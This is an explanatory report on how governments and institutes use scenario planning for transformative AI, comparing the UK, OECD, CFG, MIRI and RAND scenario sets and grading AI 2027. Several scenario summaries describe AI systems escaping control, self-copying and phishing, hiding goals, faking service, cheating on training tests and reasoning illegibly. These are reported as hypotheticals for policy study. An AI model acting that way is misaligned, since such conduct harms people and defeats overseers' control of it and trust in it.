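# Scenario planning for transformative AI: how published futures differ and which preparations hold across them

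## What is scenario planning, and why use it for transformative AI?

Scenario planning is a way to prepare for a future that nobody can predict with much confidence. Planners write several accounts of what could happen, ask what they would do in each, and check which of their plans would still make sense if a different account came true. The method grew out of nuclear strategy and the oil business. Governments, research institutes and independent authors now apply it to artificial intelligence, where informed people disagree by decades about when machines will match human abilities, and disagree about what would happen afterwards.

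### The basic terms

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The definition goes back to a 2016 essay by Holden Karnofsky of the charitable funder Open Philanthropy. It applies to any kind of system that has this effect on the world. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by ability, as AI that does most cognitive work at or above human level. Authors define that threshold differently, so a date for AGI means little unless the reader knows whose definition it uses. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

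Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence. People disagree about how fast it would be and how to measure it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt et al., 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, contrasts two measures. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses calendar time: a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months to years, and a slow one decades or centuries. The AI researcher Paul Christiano uses economic output, and calls a takeoff slow if the economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. Even that would be extremely rapid growth by historical standards. The two measures can give different results if systems improve inside a laboratory long before anyone else can use them.

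A scenario is a coherent description of one way the future could go. It need not be likely, and it is a prediction only if its writers present it as one. Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, two early practitioners, defined a scenario as a hypothetical sequence of events constructed to focus attention on causes and decision points, according to *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026), a paper on generating scenarios by computer. A branch is one of the alternative courses that events can take from a shared starting point. For example, two scenarios might agree up to the year in which AI does most AI research and then diverge.

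Deep uncertainty means that people cannot agree on the probabilities of the possible outcomes, or even on what those outcomes are. A government preparing for superintelligence faces deep uncertainty because, unlike an insurer pricing house fires, it has no past records from which to estimate the odds.

### Forecasts, scenarios and visions

Writing about the future of AI mixes three activities, and much confusion comes from taking one for another.

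Forecasting means estimating how likely something is to happen by a certain date. In August 2026 Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project, a research group that regularly publishes forecasts, gave a 60% chance that by January 2030 a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. He assumed that development would go as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it.

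Scenario planning means working out what we would do in each of several possible futures. The economist Anton Korinek laid out three: business as usual, AGI in about twenty years, and AGI in about five. A labour ministry could work out which training schemes and benefits it would want in place for each, without first deciding which future it expects.

Vision-writing describes the future we want. Convergence Analysis, an AI risk research organisation, collects "theories of victory", which describe how humanity might avoid an existential catastrophe. One relies on strong international regulation. Someone can find that future attractive and worth working for but still think it improbable.

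A single text can serve more than one of these purposes. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed story of rapid AI progress. It reads as a scenario, but they have since graded it against events, as they would a forecast.

### From nuclear war to the oil shock

Kahn worked at RAND in the 1950s, where he wrote out ways a nuclear war might start and unfold so that officials could think through decisions nobody had ever had to take. Businesses picked up the idea through the oil company Shell, and *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985) gives an insider's account. Pierre Wack was working for Shell's French company when its planners became intrigued by Kahn's approach, and he later ran the group's business environment division in London. Shell was then planning six years ahead, on the unintended assumption that things would continue much as before. The French team instead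 built four scenarios from two open questions, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether France would liberalise its oil market. The scenarios disappointed them, because combining obvious uncertainties had produced only obvious and conflicting strategies.

The planners rescued the exercise by separating what was still uncertain from what was already settled but had yet to take effect. Wack's example was monsoon rain on the upper Ganges: once it has fallen, a flood will follow downstream within days. Shell's planners went through the oil-exporting countries one by one and found that none had both ample reserves and an ample ability to spend the revenue. The countries with the most oil to spare therefore had little reason to pump as much as the West expected to buy. In September 1972 the planners showed top management one family of scenarios in which supply broke down and a second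 in which there was enough oil. One scenario in the second family required what they called three miracles at once: huge discoveries in every oil province, exporters happy to drain their reserves, and no war or accident that would require spare capacity. The planners included it to show managers how much their existing plans took for granted.

The shock came in October 1973. Shell was ready for it, although its scenarios had placed it in 1975. Wack was praising work he led, so we would need better evidence to judge whether such exercises improve decisions. But his account shows that scenario planning can include prediction, contrary to a common view. By 1973 the planners regarded a steep rise in oil prices as certain, but they were unsure how soon it would come, how steep it would be, and how governments would react. Harvard Business Review (2013) later made the stronger claim that Shell's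 method had never really been about predicting the future.

Wack objected to relying on a single forecast. He argued that forecasts are often right because the world often does not change, but that they fail just when they are needed most. In the summer of 1981, the median forecast from five prominent forecasters was that the American economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%.

### What a date for AGI leaves open

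AI forecasts have a similar problem, starting with how the question is worded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published in leading AI venues. The survey asked some of them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their pooled answers gave a 50% chance by 2047. It asked others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, which it called full automation of labour, and their pooled answers gave a 50% chance by 2116.

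Sarma and colleagues report two medians from this survey that are 69 years apart, one for when machines could do all tasks and a later one for all occupations. The gap is puzzling because an occupation seems to be a bundle of tasks, so whatever can do all tasks should be able to do all jobs. Their RAND review, which language models drafted and researchers checked, attributes the later date to full automation requiring economic deployment as well as capability. The survey's wording does not support that, because both questions told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause. Some respondents may have read adoption into the second question anyway. They had also just been asked about truck drivers, surgeons and other particular jobs, and thinking through those cases may have made them answer more carefully. Also, only the first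 question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

Smaller changes in wording also affected the answers. For the tasks question, researchers asked for the year matching a given probability put the 50% mark 17 years away, while those asked for the probability at a given year put it 34 years away. A minister using the survey to judge how long the country has would get a different answer depending on the wording.

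Expert estimates have changed a lot in the three years since then. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported in October that the co-founder of Google DeepMind expects AGI, meaning human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, in two to three years. The forecast comes from an interview with *The Wall Street Journal Magazine*, and 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026) gives the years as 2028 or perhaps 2029. The AI Futures Project's forecasters also expect early dates, and they revise them often. Their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within about three months.

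One reason to give Hassabis's date less weight against the forecasts of thousands of researchers is that he heads an AI laboratory and has money and reputation at stake. Sarma and colleagues also warn that such companies' forecasts and investments can reinforce each other. Recent experience is a reason to give his date more weight. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with strong records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, and company leaders were only a little too optimistic. This is a good reason to distrust 2047 as a planning date but a weaker reason to trust 2028, because being roughly right about 18 months of progress is easier than naming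 the year of an event that has never happened.

Even if we knew when transformative AI would arrive, we would not know how fast takeoff would be, who would control the systems, or how hard it would be to make them safe. Knowing the probability of an event is also not enough to decide what to do about it. As Sarma and colleagues point out, telling an official that an event has a 20% chance reveals little about whether a given policy would raise or lower that chance. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They choose contingencies that are plausible and serious, and for which they are unprepared.

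Scenario planning still requires some forecasting. If one policy works in half the scenarios and its rival works in the other half, somebody has to judge which half is likelier. Convergence Analysis accepts this and argues that scenarios show which questions are worth forecasting, namely those whose answers would change the choice of policy. Most questions about AI will not meet that test, so forecasters can skip them. Convergence Analysis also argues that forecasters of AI risk lack their usual starting point, a base rate drawn from similar past events. In one long tournament, superforecasters and subject experts argued for months about the chance of human extinction from AI and their estimates did not converge, so a plan that depends on settling that disagreement would be delayed for a long time.

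### Explore, then evaluate

In 2024, Convergence Analysis set out a two-part procedure for scenario planning, called AI Clarity. Most work in the field fits into one part or the other.

In the first part of the programme that Convergence Analysis described, researchers explore scenarios. They trace plausible pathways to catastrophe, collect published AI scenarios, and identify the parameters on which those scenarios differ, such as the time left before transformative AI. They then combine values of these parameters to generate new scenarios. In the second part, researchers evaluate strategies. They gather existing proposals, test how each performs across the scenarios, and recommend the ones that best reduce existential risk across all of them. Convergence Analysis chose existential risk as its criterion, but a finance ministry could run the same procedure with employment or tax revenue instead.

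For example, planners could combine Korinek's three cases for when AGI arrives with three cases that the AI company Anthropic uses for how hard it is to make AI safe: optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic. They could then test a strategy, such as a ten-year programme to train government specialists to inspect AI systems, against the nine resulting scenarios. If AGI is twenty years away, the specialists are ready in time however hard safety proves to be. If it is five years away, the programme is half finished when it is needed, which matters little in the optimistic case and a great deal in the pessimistic one. Having seen where the plan fails, the planners might keep the programme and add a crash course for a few dozen people in the first year, without having to forecast which scenario will occur.

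Considering the parameters together matters because they interact. Most people worried about AI would rather have twenty years than five before transformative AI arrives, but Convergence Analysis notes that if safety turned out to be easy, the technology's benefits might make the earlier date better. However, the number of combinations grows quickly. In a study of European competition law, Hua and Belfield chose parameters that yield 486 combinations. This was far too many to reason through by hand, so they examined nearly all of the parameters one at a time.

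### One story, or an old set of stories

Two things commonly go wrong, and both are easy to miss from inside a planning exercise.

One danger is fitting a plan to a single story. Readers who find the first half of a vivid scenario convincing tend to accept the rest. *AI 2027* is a good example because so much of it held up. By the AI Futures Project's own grading in August 2026, AI was progressing at roughly 70 to 90% of the speed in the story. But the story also had the Chinese government bringing the country's AI projects together by mid-2026 and giving priority to acquiring computing power for them, and the project saw no sign that this had happened. A planner who relied on the story for the pace of progress would have done well, but one who also based a China policy on it would have been preparing for the wrong rival. Shell's planners guarded against their own favourite story by working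 out what the company would lose if it prepared for an oil shock that didn't come for five years, or for fifteen. Most plans for AI could use a similar check of what would be lost by preparing if AGI comes late, and by not preparing if it comes early.

The other risk is that nobody updates the scenarios. A planning workshop requires a few experts, a facilitator and many hours from senior people, and typically yields three to five narratives. Abdelwahed and colleagues observe that organisations cannot feasibly repeat it whenever conditions change. In AI, conditions change quickly. While Sarma and colleagues were preparing their review, four leading laboratories released major new models in 25 days. A set of scenarios drawn up in early 2024 around the survey medians would have treated AGI before 2030 as an outlying case. An agency still using that set in late 2026 would give the least attention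 to the future that the head of Google DeepMind now expects.

Shell rebuilt its 1972 scenarios within about a year. By the 1973 version, the economy had recovered from recession, and the planners had dropped the whole group of scenarios in which enough oil would somehow become available. Even so, Wack found that no more than a third of the company's critical decision centres had acted on the 1972 scenarios. Schoemaker and Phadnis (2026) write in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick* that later sets had far more influence once senior leaders took ownership of them, and that Shell had to train its people and redesign its entire business planning system to make the practice last.

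## How do governments and institutes build sets of AI futures, and what is in them?

A scenario set is a group of scenarios designed together to cover different possibilities. Shell's first French set needed only four scenarios because it covered two open questions with two answers each. AI raises more questions, and each additional two-answer question doubles the number of combinations. Planners who want to cover more questions use morphological analysis, in which they list every combination of answers and remove the inconsistent ones.

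### From a list of factors to a handful of futures

Britain's Government Office for Science used this method in 2023 and recounts the process in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). The office first chose five critical uncertainties, meaning factors that are both very important and very uncertain: how capable AI would be in 2030, who would have access to it, how safe it would be, how widely people would use it, and how far countries would cooperate. It gave each factor two extreme but plausible outcomes, which makes 32 combinations.

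The team then checked whether each pair of outcomes could occur together, and removed every combination containing a pair that could not. For example, ruling out very weak AI in very wide use would remove 8 of the 32 combinations. These checks left 13 combinations, and experts voted for the five they judged most diverse and informative. A policy that works in all five published scenarios may still fail in one of the eight that passed the checks but were not chosen.

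*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), presents five scenarios developed from a list of 25 factors. CFG picked factors that could change major decisions, such as where to invest billions or whether to sign an international agreement. It then looked for factors that were as independent of one another as possible. That ruled out "upstream" causes, such as a public backlash or a Chinese move on Taiwan, and "downstream" effects, such as job losses. Nine factors remained, each expressed as a yes-or-no question.

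| Factor | What "yes" means |
|---|---|
| Useful agents | AI reliably plans and completes well-defined desk tasks of more than five steps |
| Automated AI research | AI can speed up the whole process of AI research and development at least threefold |
| Guardrails against misuse | Safeguards on closed models and biological design tools are enough to prevent large-scale misuse |
| Scalable alignment | A known method makes AI share its developer's goals even where humans can no longer judge its work accurately |
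| Narrow US lead | The leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one |
| Clear front-runner | One developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors |
| Powerful open models | Anyone can download a model whose training took more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations |
| Escalating US–China rivalry | Both governments have launched big projects to win a decisive advantage through AI |
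| Multilateral safety agreement | At least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, have a binding limit on AI development |

Nine yes-or-no factors give 2⁹ = 512 combinations, which is too many to think through carefully, so CFG's researchers judged groups of two or three answers instead. There are only 144 possible pairs of answers, and a pair is much easier to think about than a full set of nine.

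CFG ruled out, for example, an escalating US–China rivalry without automated AI research. This rule fixes two of the nine factors and leaves seven free to vary, so it removes 2⁷ = 128 of the 512 combinations. CFG states four such rules. Three of them fix two factors and remove 128 combinations each, and the fourth fixes three factors and removes 64. Some combinations break more than one rule, so the four together remove 302 combinations rather than 448, which leaves 210.

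The researchers grouped the surviving combinations into about ten types, wrote a year-by-year story for each, and sent the drafts to experts from universities, civil society and government. CFG had assumed that an AI arms race would lead to acute conflict, but reviewers argued that the rivals might settle into a long, tense standoff. CFG kept both possibilities as alternative endings to one story. After the revisions, it had five scenarios with two endings each.

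### Were CFG's exclusions justified?

A single rule can exclude a quarter of the possible futures, so the rules are worth examining closely. Readers can examine CFG's rules because it published them.

The rule against an arms race without automated research is based on the claim that AI would not become a national security priority unless it was rapidly improving itself. That claim is weak, because governments can race to develop a technology based on what they expect from it. In CFG's own arms race story, the American president starts a secret state project in 2026, after a model finds unknown flaws in widely used software. AI agents dramatically speed up research only about a year later. The story still passes the rule because the yes-or-no factors don't record when events happen. But the rule excludes a race in which research is never automated and two governments spend heavily and secretly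 on a technology that disappoints them. A finance or defence ministry might well want to plan for that.

CFG also ruled out worlds in which AI research is not automated and nobody has solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. It reasoned that misalignment matters less when AI is less capable. That would justify ignoring the alignment factor in slow worlds, but the rule excludes the ordinary slow world and keeps a stranger one, in which somebody knows how to align superhuman AI although AI cannot yet triple the speed of research. Read literally, the rule would also exclude CFG's own Plateau scenario, in which progress stalls and models keep learning to cheat on the tests used to train them.

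The two rules about automation also skew the list toward automated research, which occurs in half of the original 512 combinations but in 168 of the 210 that remain, or four in five. These shares are not probabilities, but a planner who drew futures at random from the remaining list would mostly be preparing for fast progress. CFG restored some balance when it wrote its five scenarios, two of which involve no automated research.

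The three-factor rule is closer to pure logic. It excludes a world with a clear front-runner, a narrow American lead over China and no multilateral agreement. If an American company is a year ahead of everyone, America must be at least a year ahead of China. The exception for an agreement also makes sense, because an international consortium could be ahead of both countries. But the front-runner might be Chinese, in which case America would have no lead, and CFG gives no reason for excluding that future. CFG's explanation also reverses its own definition by describing a narrow lead as one of at least a year. Under that description, the excluded combination would not be contradictory.

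CFG left out futures in which powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, exist without large-scale misuse. This omission is the choice most likely to mislead a policymaker. CFG says such futures are not unlikely, but it thought misuse more relevant to policy and wanted to keep the set small.

That is reasonable for a workshop on preventing harm, but it is a bad basis for deciding whether to restrict open models, because a restriction will nearly always look worthwhile if openness nearly always ends badly. A fair test needs at least one future in which open models do little damage and a ban deprives people of cheap tools and leaves them dependent on a few large companies. The British sets have a similar gap. Across the 2023 and 2026 versions, the three scenarios with the top score for access to AI all score 1 or 2 out of 5 for safety.

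The formula CFG printed for this exclusion does not match its explanation either. It removes powerful open models with inadequate guardrails, which are the misuse cases CFG wanted to keep. The guardrails factor does not cover open models. CFG must have followed the explanation rather than the formula when choosing scenarios, because the final set includes a story about this kind of misuse. Morphological analysis relies mostly on judgement to select scenarios, despite its exact-looking arithmetic. The main benefit of writing the rules down is that other people can find the mistakes.

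### Britain's five futures for 2030

The Government Office for Science updated its set of scenarios in June 2026. It separated job losses from how widely people use AI, which brought the number of uncertain factors to six. The office describes revising and rewriting its earlier scenarios, not a new round of elimination from the 64 combinations that six two-ended factors would give. It scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on each factor, with 5 meaning, for example, the most capable AI, the widest access or the best security.

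| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

These scores come from the scenario narratives, but an annex gives Slow Burn a 2 for access. A capability score of 1 still means AI substantially better than that of mid-2026. In both slow scenarios, AI writes nearly all code and outperforms experts at tasks whose results a computer can check, but it struggles with open-ended work and occasionally needs human help.

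The two slow scenarios differ in who has the technology. In Slow Burn, companies are reluctant to give AI much autonomy, a fall in AI share prices temporarily slows growth, and job losses stay mostly within a few sectors and junior roles. In Open Frontier, downloadable models nearly match the best private ones. Businesses adapt them cheaply, but criminals and hostile states use them too, and some AI systems escape their operators' control and cause service outages. China becomes the leading supplier outside the US and Europe.

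Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy also assume the same level of AI capability. In both, AI can do most tasks that a remote office worker could, including projects that would take an experienced person a month. In Augmented Growth, law, custom and a shortage of computing power keep humans involved in most tasks. Unemployment stays stable, real wages rise, and allied countries agree on safety standards. In Transformation Economy, firms automate as much as they can. Unemployment reaches recession levels, and only half of those who lose their jobs find new ones. Much of the profit leaves Britain because two American companies hold nearly the whole market. A treasury therefore could not predict whether income tax receipts would boom or collapse just from knowing how capable AI would be in 2030.

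Take-Off is the only scenario in which AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. From 2029, AI accelerates its own development, and the US government shares control of the best systems with its leading companies. China is close behind, and both sides neglect safety. The leading system conceals goals it acquired during training, and it already runs critical infrastructure. The economy grows as fast as it did in the post-war boom, while unemployment rises above recession levels.

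The earlier set, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), was deliberately gloomier. The Government Office for Science wrote it in 2023 for that year's AI Safety Summit and avoided any largely favourable scenario, because most of the experts it had consulted thought a good outcome would require government action, and the scenarios left out British policy so that officials could test policies against them. The updated set adds a more hopeful scenario, Augmented Growth, but still leaves out British policy. Its other four scenarios are based on earlier ones. AI Disappoints became Slow Burn, AI "Wild West" became Open Frontier, and AI Disrupts the Workforce became Transformation Economy. Take-Off combines Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge with much of Unpredictable Advanced AI.

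That last merger left planners without a scenario in which very powerful AI mostly behaves. Knife's Edge had combined the most capable AI with a safety score of 4, but in the new set, AI beyond expert level always comes with hidden goals, an arms race and mass unemployment. If a plan fails in Take-Off, officials will find it hard to tell which of these caused the failure. To find out, they would need to write a variant with safer AI or friendlier governments.

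The office encourages departments to adapt the scenarios. The Department of Health and Social Care kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and assumed AI would be highly capable. It asked how the health system would use advanced AI and who would profit from it. Leaving out the other scenarios makes sense if slow progress would give the department few difficult choices, but it would be a mistake if hospitals were making expensive commitments that pay off only when AI improves quickly.

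### Capability on its own

In February 2026, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a set with a narrower purpose. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, describe what AI might be able to do and leave aside most of its effects on society. They built the set by reviewing research, interviewing experts and extending past trends, rather than by listing combinations. For example, they drew on the finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete had been doubling about every seven months.

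The paper describes four trajectories for AI through 2030. If progress stalls, AI in 2030 is much as it was in 2025 and still needs detailed instructions and checking. If progress slows, AI becomes a useful assistant for well-defined jobs that take people hours or days. If it continues, AI completes many month-long professional tasks on a computer but has trouble learning on the job and coping with messy real situations. If it accelerates, AI matches or surpasses humans at cognitive work and can pursue broad goals on its own. The paper assigns no probabilities and finds too little evidence to dismiss any of the four.

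Each trajectory has two variants, which is useful because AI does not improve evenly. One variant of continued progress is a "forgetful" AI, and the other works only in the digital world. Every trajectory is scored on nine human abilities, including language, creativity, memory and physical manipulation, using a five-level scale whose top level is human performance. Leading systems in late 2024 were at level 2 or 3 on all nine. The scale suits a labour ministry asking which jobs AI could do, but it is less suited to the superintelligence variant because it cannot show how far a system exceeds human ability.

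The three faster trajectories closely resemble the three speeds of progress in the British update, which has no scenario where progress stalls. The OECD paper uses information up to October 2025. The Government Office for Science wrote its update after February 2026, when leading models could complete about half of software tasks that take people 12 hours. In March 2024, they managed the same success rate only on tasks that take people about 4 minutes. A scenario in which AI stays at its 2025 level was therefore harder to defend by the time of the British update.

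Agreement between these sets is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the same people worked on them. Hamish Hobbs, the OECD paper's lead author, also advised on the British update and contributed to CFG's scenarios, as did his co-author Dexter Docherty to CFG's. Shared advisers can improve a set by passing on what they have learned, but they can also bring the same blind spot to several sets. The missing future with safe open models may be an example.

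### CFG's five stories and ten endings

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* arranges its scenarios by whether automated research quickly produces autonomous, general-purpose AI or progress levels off into narrower tools, and by whether one actor dominates advanced AI or many compete. These allow only four combinations, so other factors also distinguish the scenarios. Diplomacy and Arms race, for example, both involve fast progress but differ in whether governments come to trust each other enough to cooperate. Each scenario starts in mid-2025, splits in two, and ends between 2028 and 2032.

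In "Plateau", developers run short of good training data and AI agents remain unreliable at long tasks. The leading company, the fictional FrontierAI, bets on one last training run with five times the computing power used for any public model. If the run disappoints, investors pull out and AI becomes a cheap everyday tool, an ending CFG calls "A bright winter". If the run succeeds, the ending is "Decentralised mayhem", in which a rival soon publishes a comparable model, outsiders strip out its safeguards, and automated hacking overwhelms small companies and local governments.

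In *Big AI*, five American firms control AI agents that are useful but imperfect. The US restricts open models, and the outcome depends on how far the restriction reaches and how Europe copes. In *The agent economy*, a European company builds a competitive model and customers keep some choice. In *Silicon blackmail*, the US also bars cloud providers from hosting the training of large open models, even abroad. Europe remains dependent on the American firms, which begin to suspend their services when it enforces its own rules.

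In Diplomacy, an AI agent called Nova copies itself to rented servers and takes in about $140,000, mostly through phishing, before the authorities shut it down. The incident alarms the public, and governments start funding safety research together. The US and China later agree to keep their most capable models off the market. In Licensed utopia, researchers learn to detect deception inside AI systems, and a treaty allows licensed companies to develop them under inspection. In Unstable pause, new systems no longer reason in text that humans can read. Alignment research falls behind, and both countries start using the restricted models again in secure government projects.

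In "Arms race", the US and China run secret state projects, and China steals American models. China proposes a pause, but the US rejects it because neither side could verify it. In "Hot war", China then invades Taiwan, and automated weapons respond faster than commanders can think. In "Multipolar world", China blockades Taiwan instead, and a nuclear standoff ends in an uneasy truce between American, Chinese and European blocs.

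In *Take-off*, companies automate their own research until their staff no longer understand the results. In *The cognitive revolution*, this automation leads to material abundance and government led by machines. In *Loss of control*, the AI has only been pretending to serve people, and it reshapes the world for purposes its developers never intended.

In Plateau, Diplomacy and Take-off, the ending depends mainly on a technical fact: whether a training run works, whether researchers find a way to detect deception, or whether the AI's goals are what they appear to be. The ending depends on a government's decision only in Big AI and Arms race. The set is therefore more useful for checking whether a plan survives bad luck than for helping a government choose between national strategies.

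### Sets that branch on what governments choose

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) starts from those strategies. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit concerned that AI could cause human extinction, and they expect extremely capable AI on the current course. Their four scenarios differ in how governments respond.

In Light-Touch, private companies lead AI development and governments mostly leave them alone, much as they did in May 2025, when Barnett and Scher were writing. In the US National Project, the US government becomes heavily involved in development, races to build superintelligence, and uses its advantage to control AI worldwide. In Threat of Sabotage, great powers slow each other's AI development by threatening to damage any project that looks dangerous. In Off Switch and Halt, countries first build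 the legal and technical means to stop dangerous AI everywhere, then use them for a moratorium that could last decades.

The world could also pass from one scenario to another. An American project that frightened China might lead to mutual threats of sabotage, and the monitoring those threats require might grow into an agreed system for halting AI. Barnett and Scher doubt that Light-Touch can last, because governments are unlikely to leave private companies in charge of technology that decides wars.

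Threat of Sabotage requires security at AI companies to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing models, but weak enough for rival governments to see what is going on and interfere. Those governments must also be able to act before a rival gains a decisive lead. This is easier while training a leading model takes many thousands of advanced chips, and harder if developers learn to use fewer.

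Barnett and Scher rate each scenario on four dangers: losing control of AI, misuse, war, and a lasting bad regime. They rate the halt low on the first three and medium on the last. They rate the national project high on everything except misuse, Light-Touch high on loss of control and misuse, and Threat of Sabotage high only on war. These ratings are their own judgements, and they openly favour the halt.

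The comparison also seems uneven, because the national project's rating includes the chance that it fails to control what it builds, while the halt's rating appears to cover only a halt that countries obey. Barnett and Scher list difficulty of implementation as a drawback, but a halt that several countries secretly broke would bring its own dangers. A government choosing a strategy needs to compare the risks of attempting each one, including the risk that the attempt fails.

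Sets like this one need to be used differently from the British scenarios. The Government Office for Science left British policy out of its scenarios so that officials could add their own. Barnett and Scher distinguish their futures by policy, so the US government cannot test a national project against a scenario in which one already exists. Smaller countries such as Canada or Britain can still test their plans against the set, because they do not control what the US and China choose.

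RAND's *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, by Pavel, Ke and colleagues, presents eight scenarios focused on who gains power. geopolitic.ro (2025) reprints RAND's summary of three. In The New '90s, centralised development of AGI strengthens the United States and leaves other countries behind. In Cold War 2, decentralised development strengthens America's rivals, especially China. In The Corked Bottle, the world stops developing AGI after a large-scale malfunction. Whether centralisation helps the United States presumably depends on which country it happens in, since a single Chinese project could have the opposite effect.

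In The Corked Bottle, as in the more cooperative futures in other sets, an accident is bad enough to frighten governments but leaves them able to respond. Governments in CFG's Diplomacy start working together after Nova's escape, and those in Britain's Augmented Growth do so after a series of malfunctions and attacks. A country that waits for such a warning will be unprepared if the early accidents are too minor to change anyone's mind, or if the first major one is beyond repair. Barnett and Scher propose building the means to stop AI before governments have agreed to use them, which would at least save time if the warning came.

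## What do detailed storylines and role-playing games add?

A scenario set covers many possibilities but reveals little about the order of events. A storyline follows one scenario step by step, so its writers have to decide what happens first and what it leads to. They also have to work out who could have prevented each step and why nobody did. Role-playing games go further by having a different person make each actor's choices.

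### Writing a future one period at a time

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027*, the best-known storyline about AI, in chronological order. They began with the months up to mid-2025, asked what would most plausibly come next, and continued until they reached an ending. Then they discarded the draft and repeated the process. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and on comments from more than 100 people.

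The story follows OpenBrain, an invented American company whose competitors are three to nine months behind. Its AI agents are impressive but unreliable in 2025. They become good at coding in 2026, and OpenBrain uses them to speed up its own research. In 2027 a system called Agent-4 makes that research about fifty times faster. OpenBrain doesn't know whether Agent-4 shares its goals, and DeepCent, its Chinese rival, is only two months behind. OpenBrain may lose control of Agent-4 if it keeps using the system, but may be overtaken by DeepCent if it stops.

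The story then splits into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending. The authors wrote the race ending first, following their best guesses without aiming for any particular result, and it ends in human extinction. They added the slowdown ending because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. In it, people survive, but a small group gains lasting control of the world's most powerful technology. Readers should not treat the two endings as equally likely, because the authors had to depart from their best guesses to reach the second.

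The title has also misled people. The authors chose 2027 because it was the single most likely year for AGI, but according to the AI Futures Project's *Footnotes* to the story, their medians ranged from 2028 to 2035. The most likely year can come before the median when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. Suppose someone gives 2027 a 20% chance, gives each of the next three years 10%, and spreads the rest over later decades. The most likely year is 2027, but the chance that AGI has arrived reaches 50% only at the end of 2030. A ministry that read 2027 as the authors' median would have planned for an earlier date than any of them expected.

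### How AI 2027 has fared

*AI 2027* puts dates and figures on much of its story so that people can check it later. The AI Futures Project has graded its own scenario twice, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) and *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (August 2026).

| What the story predicted | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, by mid-2025 | The best score was 74.5% |
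| The leading company's annual revenue reaches $18 billion in 2025 | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| Investors value the leading company at $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached that value by October |
| The leading American company is 3–9 months ahead of its American rivals | The lead was 0–2 months |
| China's best models are about six months behind in mid-2026 | The gap was about four months on one combined measure |
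| The leading company can keep out criminal hackers and disloyal staff by mid-2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI were not yet secure against AI agents |

In February the authors used their numerical results to calculate how fast reality was moving relative to the story, with 100% meaning that it had kept up. The result for 2025 was about 65%. Averaging all fifteen predictions equally would have given 75%, because seven of them concerned computing power, which mostly grew on schedule. The authors preferred to average over categories because they learn more about AI's progress from its abilities than from the amount of hardware.

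By August their estimate had risen to between 70 and 90%. But the group had also dropped some old predictions from the calculation, including those for mid-2025 test scores, which the story had predicted poorly. Part of the rise may therefore come from the new list and not from faster progress. The choice of curve mattered just as much. The length of coding task that AI could complete grew at 104% of the pace of one curve from the authors' model, but at only 66% of the pace of the curve they had originally published, which contained an error. The group deserves credit for publishing these details, but the result depends so much on the method that someone outside the group should do the assessment.

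Other forecasters provide a fairer comparison. The Epoch AI post *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey of predictions for the end of 2025. Respondents were also too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, expecting 88% when the result was 81%. Their revenue forecasts were much less accurate than *AI 2027*'s, putting the leading companies' combined revenue at about half of what it was. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that helped with the original timeline, had expected AI to take about three times as long to outperform the best human programmers as the other forecasters did. Progress since then looks closer to the story's pace than to a third of it, but it won't be clear which forecast was more accurate until AI reaches that level.

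A more serious criticism is that these storylines have predicted technology better than politics and culture. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviews a storyline that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 about the years up to 2026. Its technical forecasts held up, such as chatbots that write notes to themselves before answering, but most of its political and cultural ones did not. At least one important exception was the forecast of sweeping controls on AI chip exports. *AI 2027* shows much the same pattern. It did well on coding and revenue but misjudged the Chinese government. Its biggest numerical miss was on how much the public would care about AI, although its authors suspect they chose a poor survey to measure this.

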